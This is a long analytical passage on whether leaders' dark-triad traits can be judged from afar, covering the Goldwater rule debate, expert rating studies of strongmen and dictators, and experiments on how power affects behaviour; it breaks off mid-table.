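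In 1991 Post told a congressional hearing that Saddam Hussein had "malignant narcissism", which combines severe narcissism with paranoia, aggression and a lack of conscience. He based this on several biographies and interviews with people who knew Saddam. Kroll and Pouncey (2016), in *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule*, explain that the label was meant to show Congress and the public that appealing to Saddam's humanity would be futile. Post also described him as a calculating man who had changed course before when his survival required it, but who could be extremely dangerous if cornered. Saddam stayed in Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove him out. Post's forecast was useful advice for a negotiator, but it was hard to prove wrong because it allowed for both retreat and defiance.

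Outsiders can rarely check how accurate such profiles are, because intelligence agencies keep most of them secret. At least one contained a serious factual error. In 1993 the CIA told members of Congress that Haiti's exiled president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, had received psychiatric treatment in Montreal, but the hospital had no record of him.

### Counting words

Margaret Hermann, an American political scientist, developed a method that depends less on the analyst's judgement. It scores leaders on seven traits, including need for power, distrust of others and self-confidence, by counting certain words and phrases in what they say. To score "conceptual complexity", the analyst counts words that allow for exceptions or uncertainty, such as "possibly" and "trend", and words that don't, such as "absolutely" and "certainly". A leader who uses 60 of the first kind and 40 of the second scores 60%,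 which the analyst compares with the average for other leaders. Hermann prefers unrehearsed interviews to speeches, which someone else may have written.

Two analysts who follow the same rules should get nearly the same score, whatever they think of the leader, and a computer can do the counting. But none of the seven traits belongs to the dark triad. A high distrust score might mean that a leader is paranoid, or that his colleagues are actually plotting against him.

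Counting words to measure narcissism has worked badly. One study in Smith's review used first-person pronouns and found four American presidents more narcissistic than five Australian prime ministers (1.27 against 0.96). But presidents may say "I" more often because they head the executive alone, while prime ministers speak for a cabinet. In 2015 Angela Carey and colleagues combined data from more than 4,800 people and found almost no correlation between narcissism and saying "I" or "me". This finding also weakens one of the signs Chatterjee and Hambrick used to identify narcissistic chief executives.

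### Questionnaires filled in by other people

Most researchers now give an ordinary personality questionnaire to people who know something about the politician.

| Who or what supplied the information | Studies in the review |
|---|---|
| Experts | 18 |
| Members of the public, mostly voters | 10 |
| Both experts and the public | 2 |
| Experts, plus analysis of speeches | 1 |
| Politicians, plus ratings by other people | 1 |
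| Politicians alone | 6 |
| Speeches or other texts alone | 2 |

Fifteen of the 40 studies used one or both of two sets of expert ratings, so the 40 provide less independent evidence than they would if each had used its own data. One set is the biographers' ratings of presidents. The other comes from a survey by the political scientist Alessandro Nai, in which specialists on a country's politics used a shortened Dirty Dozen to rate candidates in elections around the world between 2016 and 2021. A bias in either set would affect many published results.

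The coverage is also lopsided. Half the studies covered only the United States, and nearly half reported something about Donald Trump. More than three-quarters came out after he won the 2016 election. Researchers who study a politician because he seems unusually dark will learn little about how dark the typical politician is.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Raters often agree moderately well, and in some of the studies very well. Ratings are useless if raters can't agree on them, but agreement doesn't make them accurate. Two biographers who have read the same hostile memoir may agree and both be wrong.

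Raters may also share a stereotype of dictators. When academics and people who had lived under the dictators rated Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il, the three men's narcissism scores fell within three points of one another. The men may have been that similar, or the raters may have been describing their idea of a typical tyrant.

To test the accuracy of remote ratings, researchers would need to compare them with a better measure of the same politicians, such as confidential ratings by people who have worked with them for years. Only one study in the review, of 231 local politicians in Britain, combined politicians' own answers with ratings by others. Politicians with higher Machiavellianism scores said they did more politicking, but the people who appraised their work did not rate them significantly worse. These results can't show whether strangers can recognise a Machiavellian politician.

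### Raters' politics

Voters judge politicians they oppose more harshly than those they support. Strong Democrats gave Trump an average Machiavellianism score of 6.50, while strong Republicans gave him 3.80. Neither group had any private knowledge of him, so most of that gap must come from differences between the raters.

Opposing voters may still broadly agree about a leader's personality. In a study of 219 Americans after the 2016 election, Clinton voters' ratings placed Trump at the 99th percentile for both sadistic and narcissistic personality features. His own voters' ratings placed him at the 98th percentile for sadistic features and the 94th for narcissistic ones. His supporters had no obvious motive to exaggerate his faults, so partisanship alone can't explain these scores. On a broader measure of personality problems, though, Clinton voters rated him much higher than his own voters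 did (196 against 148).

Dislike can also make it look as though dark traits lose votes. In several studies, Americans who saw more dark traits in a candidate liked him less or were less willing to vote for him, in one study even after the researchers allowed for party. But someone who already opposes a candidate for another reason, such as his tax policy, may then describe him as callous. Experts have political opinions too, and training in psychology gives them no special access to the candidates. The ten personality psychologists who rated Clinton and Trump during the 2016 campaign had much the same television coverage to go on as everyone else.

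### Knowing how the story ended

Raters usually know what became of a leader, and this can influence how they describe his character. In one study of 42 national leaders, the 29 "respected" leaders had lower psychopathy scores than the 13 "controversial" ones. The raters presumably knew the leaders' reputations, so the result may show only that people think worse of those who did bad things.

Among 19 presidents who served between 1897 and 2009, the three whom biographers rated most narcissistic were Theodore Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon. They started about half of the international disputes in the study, although they held office for about a sixth of the period. Narcissism may make presidents more belligerent, but the biographers' knowledge of these disputes may also have influenced their ratings. A biographer who has written chapters about Vietnam may remember Johnson as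 more domineering than he seemed in 1955.

Nai's survey may be the most direct evidence that psychopathy helps politicians win. Each additional point on experts' psychopathy ratings was associated with a 6% higher vote share. Narcissism helped some right-wing candidates, and Machiavellianism made no clear difference. But Nai collected the ratings after the elections, when the experts knew who had won, so a candidate who did surprisingly well may have seemed bolder and more ruthless. Asking the experts a month before the vote would remove that problem.

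Researchers can hide the identities of historical leaders from the people rating them. In 1986 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton took descriptions of presidents' personalities from biographies, removed identifying details and gave them to raters. This keeps raters from using what they know about a president such as Lincoln, but the biographers knew how each presidency turned out, which may have influenced their descriptions.

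### Performance mistaken for character

Voters and most experts see only what a politician does in public. Trump played a ruthless boss on a television show for years, and people who rate his personality may be partly rating that role. A candidate may insult rivals because he enjoys it or because it gets him on the news, and a viewer can't easily tell which. But a cruel leader with good manners and a careful press office will seem kinder than he is.

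Judgements that change from week to week suggest that raters are responding to a leader's public image. Researchers who analysed tweets about Barack Obama and Mitt Romney before the 2012 election found that people generally described Romney as the more Machiavellian. These impressions shifted after prominent events, though neither man's personality is likely to have changed that fast.

Remote assessment is most convincing when the evidence covers many years and comes from people who dealt with the leader in private, especially before he was powerful. It can then support a rough ranking of many leaders, but the error for any one leader is too large to justify a precise percentile.

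### The *Fact* poll and the 1973 rule

In July 1964, a week after the Republicans nominated Senator Barry Goldwater for president, the publisher Ralph Ginzburg wrote to 12,356 psychiatrists. His only question was whether Goldwater was psychologically fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied, 571 said they did not know enough about him, 657 said he was fit and 1,189 said he was not. Ginzburg's magazine, *Fact*, put the last figure on its cover just before the election.

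That number was slightly less than half of those who answered and fewer than one in ten of those Ginzburg had asked. *Fact* also printed 38 pages of the psychiatrists' comments. Some defended Goldwater or criticised the poll. Others called him paranoid, a "dangerous lunatic" or an "anal character", and one thought he identified more with his mother than with his father. Martin-Joy notes in *Introduction to the Special Section on the Goldwater Rule* (2017) that Ginzburg was later shown to have shaped the results.

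Goldwater lost the election and sued for libel. A jury ordered Ginzburg and the magazine, but not the psychiatrists, to pay him $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 1969, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1970.

The American Psychiatric Association had condemned the poll, and in 1973 it put a rule against such comments in its first code of ethics. Psychiatrists may speak to the public about psychiatric matters in general, but "it is unethical for a psychiatrist to offer a professional opinion" about a public figure without having examined the person and obtained proper authorization. People soon called this the Goldwater rule.

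### What changed in 2017

The 1973 text of the Goldwater rule never mentions diagnosis, but many psychiatrists took "professional opinion" to mean a diagnosis. In March 2017, two months after Trump took office, the American Psychiatric Association's ethics committee interpreted the term more broadly. The psychiatrist H. Steven Moffic wrote in *The Goldwater Rule or Not, Our Country Needs Psychiatry* (Psychiatric Times) that this extended the rule to any public psychiatric analysis of a public figure. The association considers even a statement that someone has no mental illness to be a professional opinion.

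The association regarded this as a clarification, but critics thought it had turned a caution into a ban. Allen Dyer, who helped write the original rule, complained in 2020 that people had come to read it as a "gagging order", according to a BMJ article reproduced in Giese's *Mental Health Experts Warned against the Dangers but were Silenced*. Dyer had intended it as a principle to guide professional judgement.

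Four months after the 2017 change, journalists misleadingly reported that a different body, the American Psychoanalytic Association, had told its members they could ignore the rule. *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* (Psychiatric News, 2017) explains that the rule had never applied to that association, whose ethics code covers only clinical practice. The association's leaders had emailed members that it would comment on issues but not on particular politicians, and that members were free to speak as individuals. Its president said that a member who publicly diagnosed a politician would be acting unprofessionally but not breaking the ethics code.

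Other professions have similar standards. In 2017 the American Medical Association told doctors not to diagnose people in the news whom they had not examined, and the president of the American Psychological Association said much the same about psychologists. But the Goldwater rule applies only to members of the American Psychiatric Association, of whom there were about 37,000 in 2017, and it no longer applies to psychiatrists who resign.

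### The 2026 letter

On 13 April 2026, during the American war with Iran, the psychiatrists James Gilligan, Prudence Gourguechon, Bandy Lee and James Merikangas and the economist Jeffrey Sachs wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress about President Trump. Trump had threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight", and the signatories called his behaviour a constitutional emergency.

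*Letter to the Senate and the House Majority and Minority Leaders*, which Lee published, says that forensic experts have identified the "Dark Triad" in the president "across dozens of independent assessments", but that this is neither a diagnosis nor a clinical verdict. The signatories asked Congress to take back its authority over war, consult senior officials urgently about preventing escalation, and begin talks with the vice president and cabinet about his fitness under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, which lets them transfer a president's powers if he can't do the job.

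The psychological argument is weaker than its wording suggests. Assessments by people who have all watched the same speeches and read the same posts aren't independent evidence. The signatories also claimed that when people with dark-triad profiles face situations they can't control, they "do not recalibrate. They escalate." Dark-triad research consists mainly of modest correlations across large groups, which can't show what one president will do in one crisis. The reason to worry about a leader who threatens to destroy a civilisation is the threat itself, which members of Congress could read for themselves.

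Later that month, 36 doctors and other clinicians issued a broader statement that Trump was mentally unfit and that his removal was urgent. It mostly concerned what they saw as cognitive decline, delusional beliefs and loss of self-control, not dark traits. Kroll and Pouncey both signed it. Peace and Health Blog's *Medical Experts Declare President Trump Too Unstable to Remain in Office* (2026) gives the full text, in which the signatories acknowledge that none of them had examined him and decline to diagnose him formally. But they repeatedly call their conclusions a "professional opinion", which is what the Goldwater rule forbids. According to MindSite News' *Donald Trump is Mentally Unfit and Should be Removed from Office* (2026), they believed the norm should be set aside temporarily because the president alone can order a nuclear strike.

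Common Dreams' *‘A Constitutional Emergency’* (2026) reports that Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman, had asked the White House physician for a full cognitive and neurological evaluation. David Nicholl and Trisha Greenhalgh, two British doctors, also favoured an impartial assessment and warned in The BMJ against diagnosing anyone from media clips.

### Is an interview better evidence?

Supporters of the rule argue that a diagnosis from afar is likely to be wrong. The American Psychiatric Association says in *APA Calls for End to 'Armchair' Psychiatry* that a proper evaluation takes more than television appearances and tweets. A psychiatrist needs the person's medical history and a complete examination of their mental state, and often talks to relatives.

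Kroll and Pouncey argue that psychiatrists routinely accept opinions formed without a personal examination. Insurers' reviewers decide which treatments to pay for without meeting the patient. In malpractice cases, experts use written records to diagnose people who have killed themselves. Until recently, candidates for board certification in psychiatry had to assess someone on videotape. Supporters of the Goldwater rule answer that a court expert must try to examine a living person and must admit that an opinion formed without an examination is limited.

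Interviews can also mislead, because people try to make a good impression. Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam (2017), in *The Goldwater Rule*, conclude that the rule rests on "dubious scientific assumptions". Lilienfeld told Emory University (2017) that examining someone directly is often unnecessary if other valid sources are available, such as interviews with family and friends. This argument is strongest for dark traits, because a manipulative person may charm an interviewer for an hour but would find it harder to hide 30 years of dealings with colleagues and creditors. Hare's checklist requires records for the same reason.

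The argument is much weaker for other conditions. Commentators have attributed one form of dementia to Trump, but Nicholl and Greenhalgh say that doctors could not diagnose it without a full clinical assessment and brain imaging (summarised in BMJ Group, 2026).

Even for dark traits, Lilienfeld's argument supports patient research with many informants much more than quick judgements from public appearances. Good informants about a sitting president are also hard to find, because former aides may be settling scores or selling books, and current ones may want to keep their jobs. Lilienfeld was unimpressed by much of what psychiatrists had published in defiance of the rule. In *The role of psychiatrists in the age of Trump* (2017), he wrote that the analyses in a well-known book about the president were bewildering as often as they were engaging.

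### Partisan diagnosis

The *Fact* poll showed how easily a publisher with a political aim can collect psychiatric insults. *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever*, a 2024 defence of the rule in Psychiatric News, predicts that without it psychiatrists would argue on opposite sides of each election and discredit the profession. This happened to some extent in 2017, when some psychiatrists publicly described Trump as a narcissist in the clinical sense, while Allen Frances, who wrote the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, said in a letter to The New York Times that Trump did not meet them.

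The rule has not stopped partisan commentary. In 2012 Keith Ablow, a psychiatrist on Fox News, argued that Newt Gingrich's infidelities suggested he would make a strong president. Other psychiatrists and many bloggers criticised Ablow, but Kroll and Pouncey say the association did not refer him for investigation. They conclude that the rule doesn't restrain people like Ablow, and that the profession can shame them without an ethics rule.

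Some supporters of the rule make exceptions that are difficult to defend. Richard Friedman, a psychiatrist and newspaper columnist, opposed remote diagnosis of the American governor Eliot Spitzer but accepted it for Saddam Hussein, and suggested that Muammar Gaddafi had malignant narcissism. Distance, propaganda and a foreign language make a dictator harder to judge than a governor, and a mistake about him could contribute to a war. A government may have good reason to want a confidential profile of an enemy, but that doesn't give a columnist a reason to publish one. At a 2017 meeting, Post, who spent his career writing such profiles, called the rule "a masterpiece of contradictions" (Psychiatric News, *Session on Goldwater Rule Elicits Diverse Reactions From Participants*, 2017).

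### Consent and patients' trust

A politician who never agreed to an examination has no good way to answer a psychiatrist's public assessment of him. If he protests angrily, viewers may take that as another symptom. Appelbaum (2017), in *Reflections on the Goldwater Rule*, defends the rule partly because such public opinions can harm living people as well as the profession's image.

Kroll and Pouncey reply that another section of the code already protects patients' secrets, and a politician the psychiatrist has never met isn't a patient. Someone who seeks the power to start wars should also expect more scrutiny than a private citizen. But consent still matters for facts that aren't public. Voters have good reason to know that a candidate lied to his investors, but much less reason to know what he told a therapist about his childhood.

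The harm to other patients might matter more. Someone who sees a psychiatrist analyzing a stranger on television may worry about confidentiality and put off getting help. This is plausible, but people who make the argument present it as a risk, not as a measured effect. Kroll and Pouncey point out that the bloggers who attacked Ablow blamed him rather than psychiatry as a whole, but this is only weak evidence that the fear is exaggerated.

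Public diagnosis can also lead people to believe that mental illness makes someone unfit for office. Medical Independent's *The ethics of public diagnosis* (2026) reports Nicholl and Greenhalgh's point that a person can be mentally ill and fit for office, or free of mental illness and unfit. For example, a president who manages bipolar disorder well may govern better than a healthy one who takes bribes.

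### What silence costs

Critics of the rule say it leaves the public with worse information. The psychiatrist Timothy Lesaca argues in *The Goldwater Rule and the cost of psychiatric silence* (2026) that if psychiatrists keep quiet, pundits with no training will analyse the president instead. Lilienfeld and his co-authors think suitably qualified psychologists may sometimes have a "duty to inform" the public, with appropriate caveats.

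Lesaca's historical examples don't show that the rule does much harm. Woodrow Wilson's wife and aides hid the effects of his stroke in 1919, and John F. Kennedy concealed serious illnesses, but both cases predate the rule, and outside psychiatrists could not have revealed conditions they did not know about. In August 1974, when Nixon was drinking heavily and wandering the White House at night, his defence secretary reportedly told the military to check any orders from Nixon before acting on them. The defence secretary did not need a diagnosis to do this because he could see how Nixon was behaving.

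Some psychiatrists claim a stronger duty to warn, modelled on the legal duty of a therapist whose patient threatens to kill someone. Supporters of the Goldwater rule object that this duty arises from treating the patient. A therapist may also be the only person who knows about a threat, whereas everyone can read a president's posts. Lee says that doctors diagnose for a patient but judge danger for society, and that they can judge danger from public information. But clinicians predict violence only moderately well even among patients they have examined, and they have no track record of predicting which presidents will start wars.

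Lesaca proposes a compromise. Psychiatrists would still not diagnose anyone from afar, but they could comment on well-documented behaviour, such as persistent impulsiveness, if they named their sources and said they had not examined the person. He prefers panels of experts to individual commentators. A panel could filter out the wildest claims, though each party would probably accuse the other of choosing the panel's members.

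### Describing traits without diagnosing

A journalist or a voter can call a senator vain and ruthless as a summary of his conduct, but saying that he has narcissistic personality disorder is a medical claim. None of the ratings of living politicians above is a diagnosis.

A commentator can easily use trait words to suggest an illness. Kels and Kels, an air force lawyer and a psychiatrist, call the distinction between a diagnosis and a professional opinion "specious". If a psychiatrist tells Congress that a president shows psychopathy and is in acute crisis, most people will take this as a diagnosis, even if the psychiatrist adds that it isn't one. The Goldwater rule covers both diagnoses and other professional opinions, so the disclaimer doesn't satisfy it either.

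Researchers can avoid most of this by reporting who rated a politician, what the raters had seen of him and how much they disagreed. Smith and colleagues note that the Goldwater rule does not automatically prohibit academic studies of leaders' traits, and many of the researchers aren't psychiatrists anyway. The rule has probably done more to discourage clinical profiles than trait studies, and such profiles are rare in recent research. Nobody has compared their accuracy with that of voters' questionnaires on the same leaders, so it is unclear whether their rarity is a loss.

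## Do autocracies select darker rulers than democracies?

An autocrat is a ruler whose decisions no court, parliament or election can overturn. Some take power in a coup or by outmanoeuvring rivals inside a ruling party, some win an election and then dismantle the checks on their power, and some inherit their position. If selection explains why so many autocrats seem cruel, those who fought for power should have had stronger dark-triad traits before they took office than democratic leaders or autocrats who inherited power.

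In *Dark Personalities in Power*, a master's thesis on Stalin's rise, Carson (2022) expects autocracies to select darker rulers than democracies do, because autocratic office offers more to people who crave power, and loose rules let them use blackmail and murder as well as charm. However, a contest in which the losers may be shot could also attract people who are unusually brave or fanatical rather than callous.

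### Fourteen strongmen

*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) is the nearest thing to a direct comparison. It uses Alessandro Nai's survey of election experts to compare 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies, including Putin, Erdoğan, Orbán, Modi and Trump, with 143 other candidates. All of them competed in elections between June 2016 and July 2019. The experts rated them from 0 to 4 on two statements per trait, such as "tends to be callous or insensitive". About six experts rated each candidate, and about a fifth of those invited took part.

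| Trait | 14 autocrats | 143 other candidates | 59 right-wing candidates among the others | Gap between autocrats and all others, in standard deviations | Gap between autocrats and right-wing others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

These gaps are very large for personality research. Nai and Toros report smaller ones, such as 0.67 for psychopathy, but their formula assumes two groups of equal size, which the figures in the table correct for. The comparison with other right-wing candidates is fairer, because the 14 autocrats are all on the right and the experts on average leaned slightly left. In that comparison, the gap in Machiavellianism could be due to chance.

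All 14 came to power through elections, so the study can't show what kind of leader a coup or a politburo selects. The causation may also run the other way, with dark leaders making countries more autocratic. The comparison group also seems to include at least one real autocrat, Paul Biya. He had already ruled Cameroon for 36 years by its 2018 election, which is in the data, but he isn't among the 14. If some of the "other candidates" were dark autocrats, the true gap is larger than the one in the table.

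Other features of the study probably exaggerate the gap. Nai and Toros counted only autocrats who had won real power, leaving out Marine Le Pen and Geert Wilders, while the other candidates included many losers. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a difference between winners and losers, since Nai found that candidates with higher psychopathy ratings won more votes. The researchers also chose the 14 autocrats by reputation, citing press articles about leaders who threaten opponents and bully journalists. The experts didn't know who would be on the list, but they had presumably read much the same news. A leader who bullies journalists is likely to be both labeled a "strongman" and rated as callous.

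These ratings also don't show that politicians in general are darker than the public. The 157 candidates averaged about 2.4 across the three traits, somewhat above the scale's midpoint of 2, but the experts did not rate ordinary people on the same statements. An ordinary person might also score 2.4 if strangers judged him by his most combative public moments. Citizens' ratings of themselves would not be a fair comparison, because people rarely call themselves callous.

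PsyPost's *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows* reports that citizens of less democratic countries tend to score higher on dark traits. If so, those countries would tend to have somewhat darker rulers even if rulers were chosen at random. Craig Neumann, a co-author of the study, suggests that citizens' traits affect democracy, but also that where people live can shape their personality. For example, someone who must bribe officials to see a doctor may reasonably become more cynical.

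### Populists

*The personality of populists* (Nai and Martínez i Coma, 2019) uses the same survey to compare 33 populists, who set the common people against a corrupt elite, with 119 mainstream candidates. After adjustment for ideology, age, sex, incumbency and other factors, populists scored 0.36 points higher in narcissism, 0.50 in psychopathy and 0.32 in Machiavellianism. Ten of the 14 strongmen are also among the 33 populists, so this result does not independently support the finding about autocrats.

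Much of the gap may come from how populists campaign. In an analysis that also accounted for how negative each campaign was, the estimated gap between populists and others who ran neutral campaigns fell to 0.30 for psychopathy and 0.04 for Machiavellianism, neither clearly different from zero. The experts may have judged candidates' personalities by how nasty their campaigns were. But callous people probably do run nastier campaigns, so adjusting for tone probably removes part of a real difference.

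*Populist voters like dark politicians* (Nai, 2022) matched expert ratings of 49 candidates in 22 elections with surveys of 70,690 people. Respondents with populist attitudes were more likely to appreciate candidates rated high on the dark triad, even after the study controlled for how close the candidate's ideology was to their own. A democracy with many populist voters could therefore elect darker leaders.

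### Does the office create the score?

The main objection to all these ratings is that autocracy allows any ruler to behave in ways that experts then score as dark. If a president who controls the courts jails an editor, an expert who reads about the arrest will rate him as more callous than an equally vindictive prime minister who wanted to jail an editor but couldn't.

The populism study gives this objection some support. Incumbents scored 0.26 points higher than challengers in narcissism, 0.39 in psychopathy and 0.48 in Machiavellianism. These gaps were about as large as those between populists and mainstream candidates in the same analysis. But the incumbents' higher scores could also mean that office had changed them or that darker leaders last longer.

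Several of the 14 strongmen had never led a national government when the experts rated them, among them Trump, Jair Bolsonaro and Matteo Salvini. Trump received the highest narcissism score of all 157 candidates (3.91) and the highest Machiavellianism score among the strongmen. He had never held public office before the 2016 election, so his conduct as president can't explain those scores, though he had already held power over people during decades of running a family business. Nikola Gruevski received the highest psychopathy score among the 14. He had already governed Macedonia for nearly ten years and was embroiled in a wiretapping scandal, so the objection may well apply to him.

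### Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il

The psychologists Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal studied dictators who faced no real elections once in power. They used a personality disorder questionnaire that can be filled in by someone other than the person being assessed. Five historians completed it for Hitler and 11 Iraqis for Saddam Hussein, and Coolidge and Segal later used it to profile Kim Jong-il. Smith and colleagues describe the agreement between raters as moderate to high.

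| Ruler | Sadistic features | Narcissistic features |
|---|---|---|
| Adolf Hitler | 75.9 | 76.9 |
| Saddam Hussein | 81.0 | 74.2 |
| Kim Jong-il | 81.1 | 76.0 |

On this scale the public averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 200 would score 76 or higher, and one in 1,000 would score 81 or higher. But the raters knew about the camps, the gas attacks and the prisons, so they were almost certain to give high scores for cruelty.

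The similarity of the scores is more informative than how high they are. Hitler and Saddam Hussein fought their way to power, whereas Kim became ruler because his father chose him. If fierce competition made dictators sadistic, Kim should have scored lower, but his score was practically the same as Saddam's. Either the raters were judging what the three regimes did, or a man can be this cruel without having won a violent contest. Kim isn't a perfect test, because he had to compete with an uncle and a half-brother to become the heir.

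Comparing dictators with democratic leaders on the same questionnaire doesn't settle the question either. In Kevin Dutton's survey of biographers, described in Scientific American, Churchill and Hitler both scored very high for psychopathy. Dutton says that Hitler had all the harmful features and fewer of the useful ones, while George Washington and Abraham Lincoln were high in fearless dominance and low in impulsiveness. This difference could mean that dictators are darker, but the biographers also knew that Hitler had started a world war, which may have influenced their ratings.

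Conduct before taking power is better evidence. At 22, Saddam Hussein took part in an attempt to assassinate Iraq's prime minister. In 1932, months before he became chancellor, Hitler publicly declared his solidarity with Nazi stormtroopers who had beaten a man to death in front of his mother. Both men showed that they were comfortable with murder before they held office. Still, people remember these episodes because of what came later, and many violent young extremists never gain power.

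### Stalin before he ruled

Stalin's early life is unusually well documented, because the tsarist police watched him for years and many Soviet archives opened in the 1990s. In 1907 he helped organise a robbery in Tiflis, now Tbilisi, in which Bolsheviks threw bombs at a cash convoy in a crowded square and reportedly killed about 40 people. When his wife died later that year, he left their baby son with her relatives and hardly saw the boy for more than a decade. According to a later KGB inquiry, he fathered a child with a girl of about 14 while in Siberian exile in his mid-thirties. He did not support her after he left. A comrade who shared his lodgings there complained that he was too much of an individualist in daily life.

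These acts suggest he was callous long before he held any office. The evidence of early narcissism is weaker, since someone who watched him in 1917 remembered him only as a "grey blur". Many stories about his childhood are also unreliable, because the people who told them already knew him as a dictator and either hated him or had to praise him.

The revolutionary underground may have hardened Stalin, or attracted people who were already hard, but it did the same for his rivals. To show that dark traits helped Stalin win, a historian would have to establish that he was darker than the men he beat. In 1918 Leon Trotsky had one man in ten shot in a regiment that had fled, and Grigory Zinoviev said that the party must win over 90 million of Soviet Russia's 100 million people and annihilate the rest. Nikolai Bukharin was milder. All three lost to Stalin, so ruthlessness was not enough. Stalin's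 advantage seems to have been patience and control over appointments, which fits Machiavellianism better than psychopathy.

In January 1923, years before Stalin became dictator, Lenin dictated a note calling him "too rude" and proposing to replace him as the party's general secretary with someone more tolerant, loyal and polite. Stalin had held the post for nine months. Lenin was a close colleague, but he had promoted Stalin for years, presumably because a ruthless organiser was useful. After Lenin's death, Stalin's colleagues read the note and kept him in his post, some of them because they feared Trotsky more.

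In 1937 and 1938 Stalin's police shot about 680,000 people. No personality test in 1907 could have predicted that number, because even a very cruel man can't kill on that scale without a police force. The historian Stephen Kotkin argues that building and running the dictatorship shaped Stalin's character more than his childhood did. Stalin's record before he took power is compatible with office having made a callous man much worse, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that office corrupted an ordinary man.

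Carson concludes that Stalin fits the dark triad and that loosely structured Soviet institutions gave him a decisive edge. But his method counts conduct in office as evidence of personality, so it can't show how much of that personality Stalin had before he took power. Carson also assumes that psychopaths are massively over-represented among business leaders, citing a figure of 21%, the same share that Brooks reported for purchasing staff.

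### Rulers who never had to compete

Most hereditary rulers did nothing to win power except be born, so if they are cruel, having beaten rivals can't be the reason.

Heirs share genes with the founder of a dynasty, but the resemblance fades quickly. If a founder was two standard deviations above average in psychopathy, and genes account for half the differences between people, a child whose other parent is average would be expected to score about half a standard deviation above average, and a grandchild about a quarter. By the third generation, heirs should be close to average unless upbringing or a choice among heirs keeps the trait high. Kim Jong-un, the third of his family to rule North Korea, had his uncle executed in 2013. But he wasn't a random grandson of the founder, because his father chose him over two older sons.

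Bashar al-Assad was training as an eye doctor in London when his elder brother, the chosen heir, died in a car crash in 1994. Assad became president of Syria in 2000, and after protests began in 2011 his forces bombed cities and tortured thousands of prisoners to death. He had shown no obvious ambition to rule, and his case suggests that a regime can produce mass cruelty even when its ruler did not fight to lead it. In Bhutan, King Jigme Singye Wangchuck inherited nearly absolute power but chose to give it up, pressing his reluctant subjects to accept elections.

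Leopold II comes closest to a natural experiment, because he ruled two countries at once. In Belgium, he inherited a constitutional throne and had to work with an elected parliament. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, his agents used hostage-taking, mutilation and killing to force people to collect rubber, and the population may have fallen by millions. The difference can't come from his personality. It could come from the lack of any check on him in the Congo, though racism and distance surely contributed. But Leopold had lobbied for years to get the Congo, so he sought his power there rather than simply inheriting it.

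These are anecdotes, and a reader could find as many gentle kings as cruel ones. The systematic evidence is poor. In 1906 the American biologist Frederick Adams Woods graded members of Europe's royal families for virtue on a ten-point scale, using descriptions in biographical works. He was studying heredity, so he had no comparison group of usurpers or elected leaders. A biographer's verdict on a king's virtue is also a crude measure of dark traits. There seems to be no study that rates hereditary rulers and rulers who seized power on the same scale, let alone one that uses only evidence from before they ruled.

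The Ottoman Empire would be a good place to start testing whether violent competition selects for callous rulers, because it changed its succession rules while the same dynasty stayed on the throne. For generations princes fought one another for the succession, and a new sultan could lawfully kill his brothers. Mehmed III had 19 of his strangled in 1595. From 1617 the throne usually went to the oldest male of the family instead. If violent competition does select for callousness, princes who won the earlier contests should look more callous in their youth than those who later waited their turn. Historians would have to disregard the killing of brothers, since almost any new sultan was expected to do it, and look at how each prince had treated servants, soldiers and tutors. They would also have to allow for the fact that many of the later princes grew up locked in the palace, which could have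 damaged them whatever their temperament.

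## Does office change behaviour? Experiments and field studies

Leaders who act cruelly may have been cruel before they gained power. To find out what power itself does to people, researchers have to give it to some who did not compete for it and compare them with similar people who got less or none. In a laboratory, they can assign power at random, which rules out selection.

### Supervisors, guards and clerks

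David Kipnis ran an early experiment of this kind in 1972. He made 28 business students supervisors in a simulated company and told them their workers were out of sight. Half got formal powers, such as raising or cutting pay and firing workers. The other half had only their title and their ability to persuade. The workers did not exist, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance so that every supervisor oversaw equally good work.

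Nearly all the students with formal powers used them. They tried to influence the workers more often than students without them did. As Kipnis's theory predicts, they also thought less of the same work and credited it to their own control. But Mead et al. (2018) point out that having power did not raise the students' self-esteem, so an inflated opinion of themselves can't explain how they treated the workers.

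The experiment had only 14 students in each group, and there seems to be no large modern replication. Some students may also have used their powers because they assumed that an experimenter who gives people the right to fire workers wants to see them use it.

The same worry applies to the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners. Several guards humiliated the prisoners, and Zimbardo stopped the study after six days. Recordings later showed one of his assistants urging a guard to be tougher. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* adds that so small a group of young men could not represent the full range of human personality. The volunteers had also answered an advertisement for a study of prison life. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland found that people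 who answered such an advertisement were more narcissistic, Machiavellian and aggressive than people who answered one that did not mention prison. Random assignment made the guards comparable to the prisoners but could not make either group typical of the public.

How people treat subordinates may also depend on how much respect their job brings. Kellogg School (2011) describes research in which people whose roles gave them power but little status tended to demean others. A minor official may therefore be ruder than a minister. It is less clear whether this applies to dictators, who receive public respect but may doubt that it is sincere.

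### Leaders who could take from their followers

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave randomly chosen Swiss business students power over other students' money. In the first of two experiments, 162 leaders each made one anonymous decision about how to pay themselves and their followers. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. A generous option cost the leader 10 points and gave followers more. A selfish option gave the leader 50 extra points but cost the followers 60 in total, reducing the group's total payout.

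Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some leaders also had a fourth, very selfish option, which gave them 150 extra points and reduced the followers' points by 180. The table shows the estimated share of leaders who chose a selfish or very selfish option.

| Options open to the leader | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 39% | 61% |
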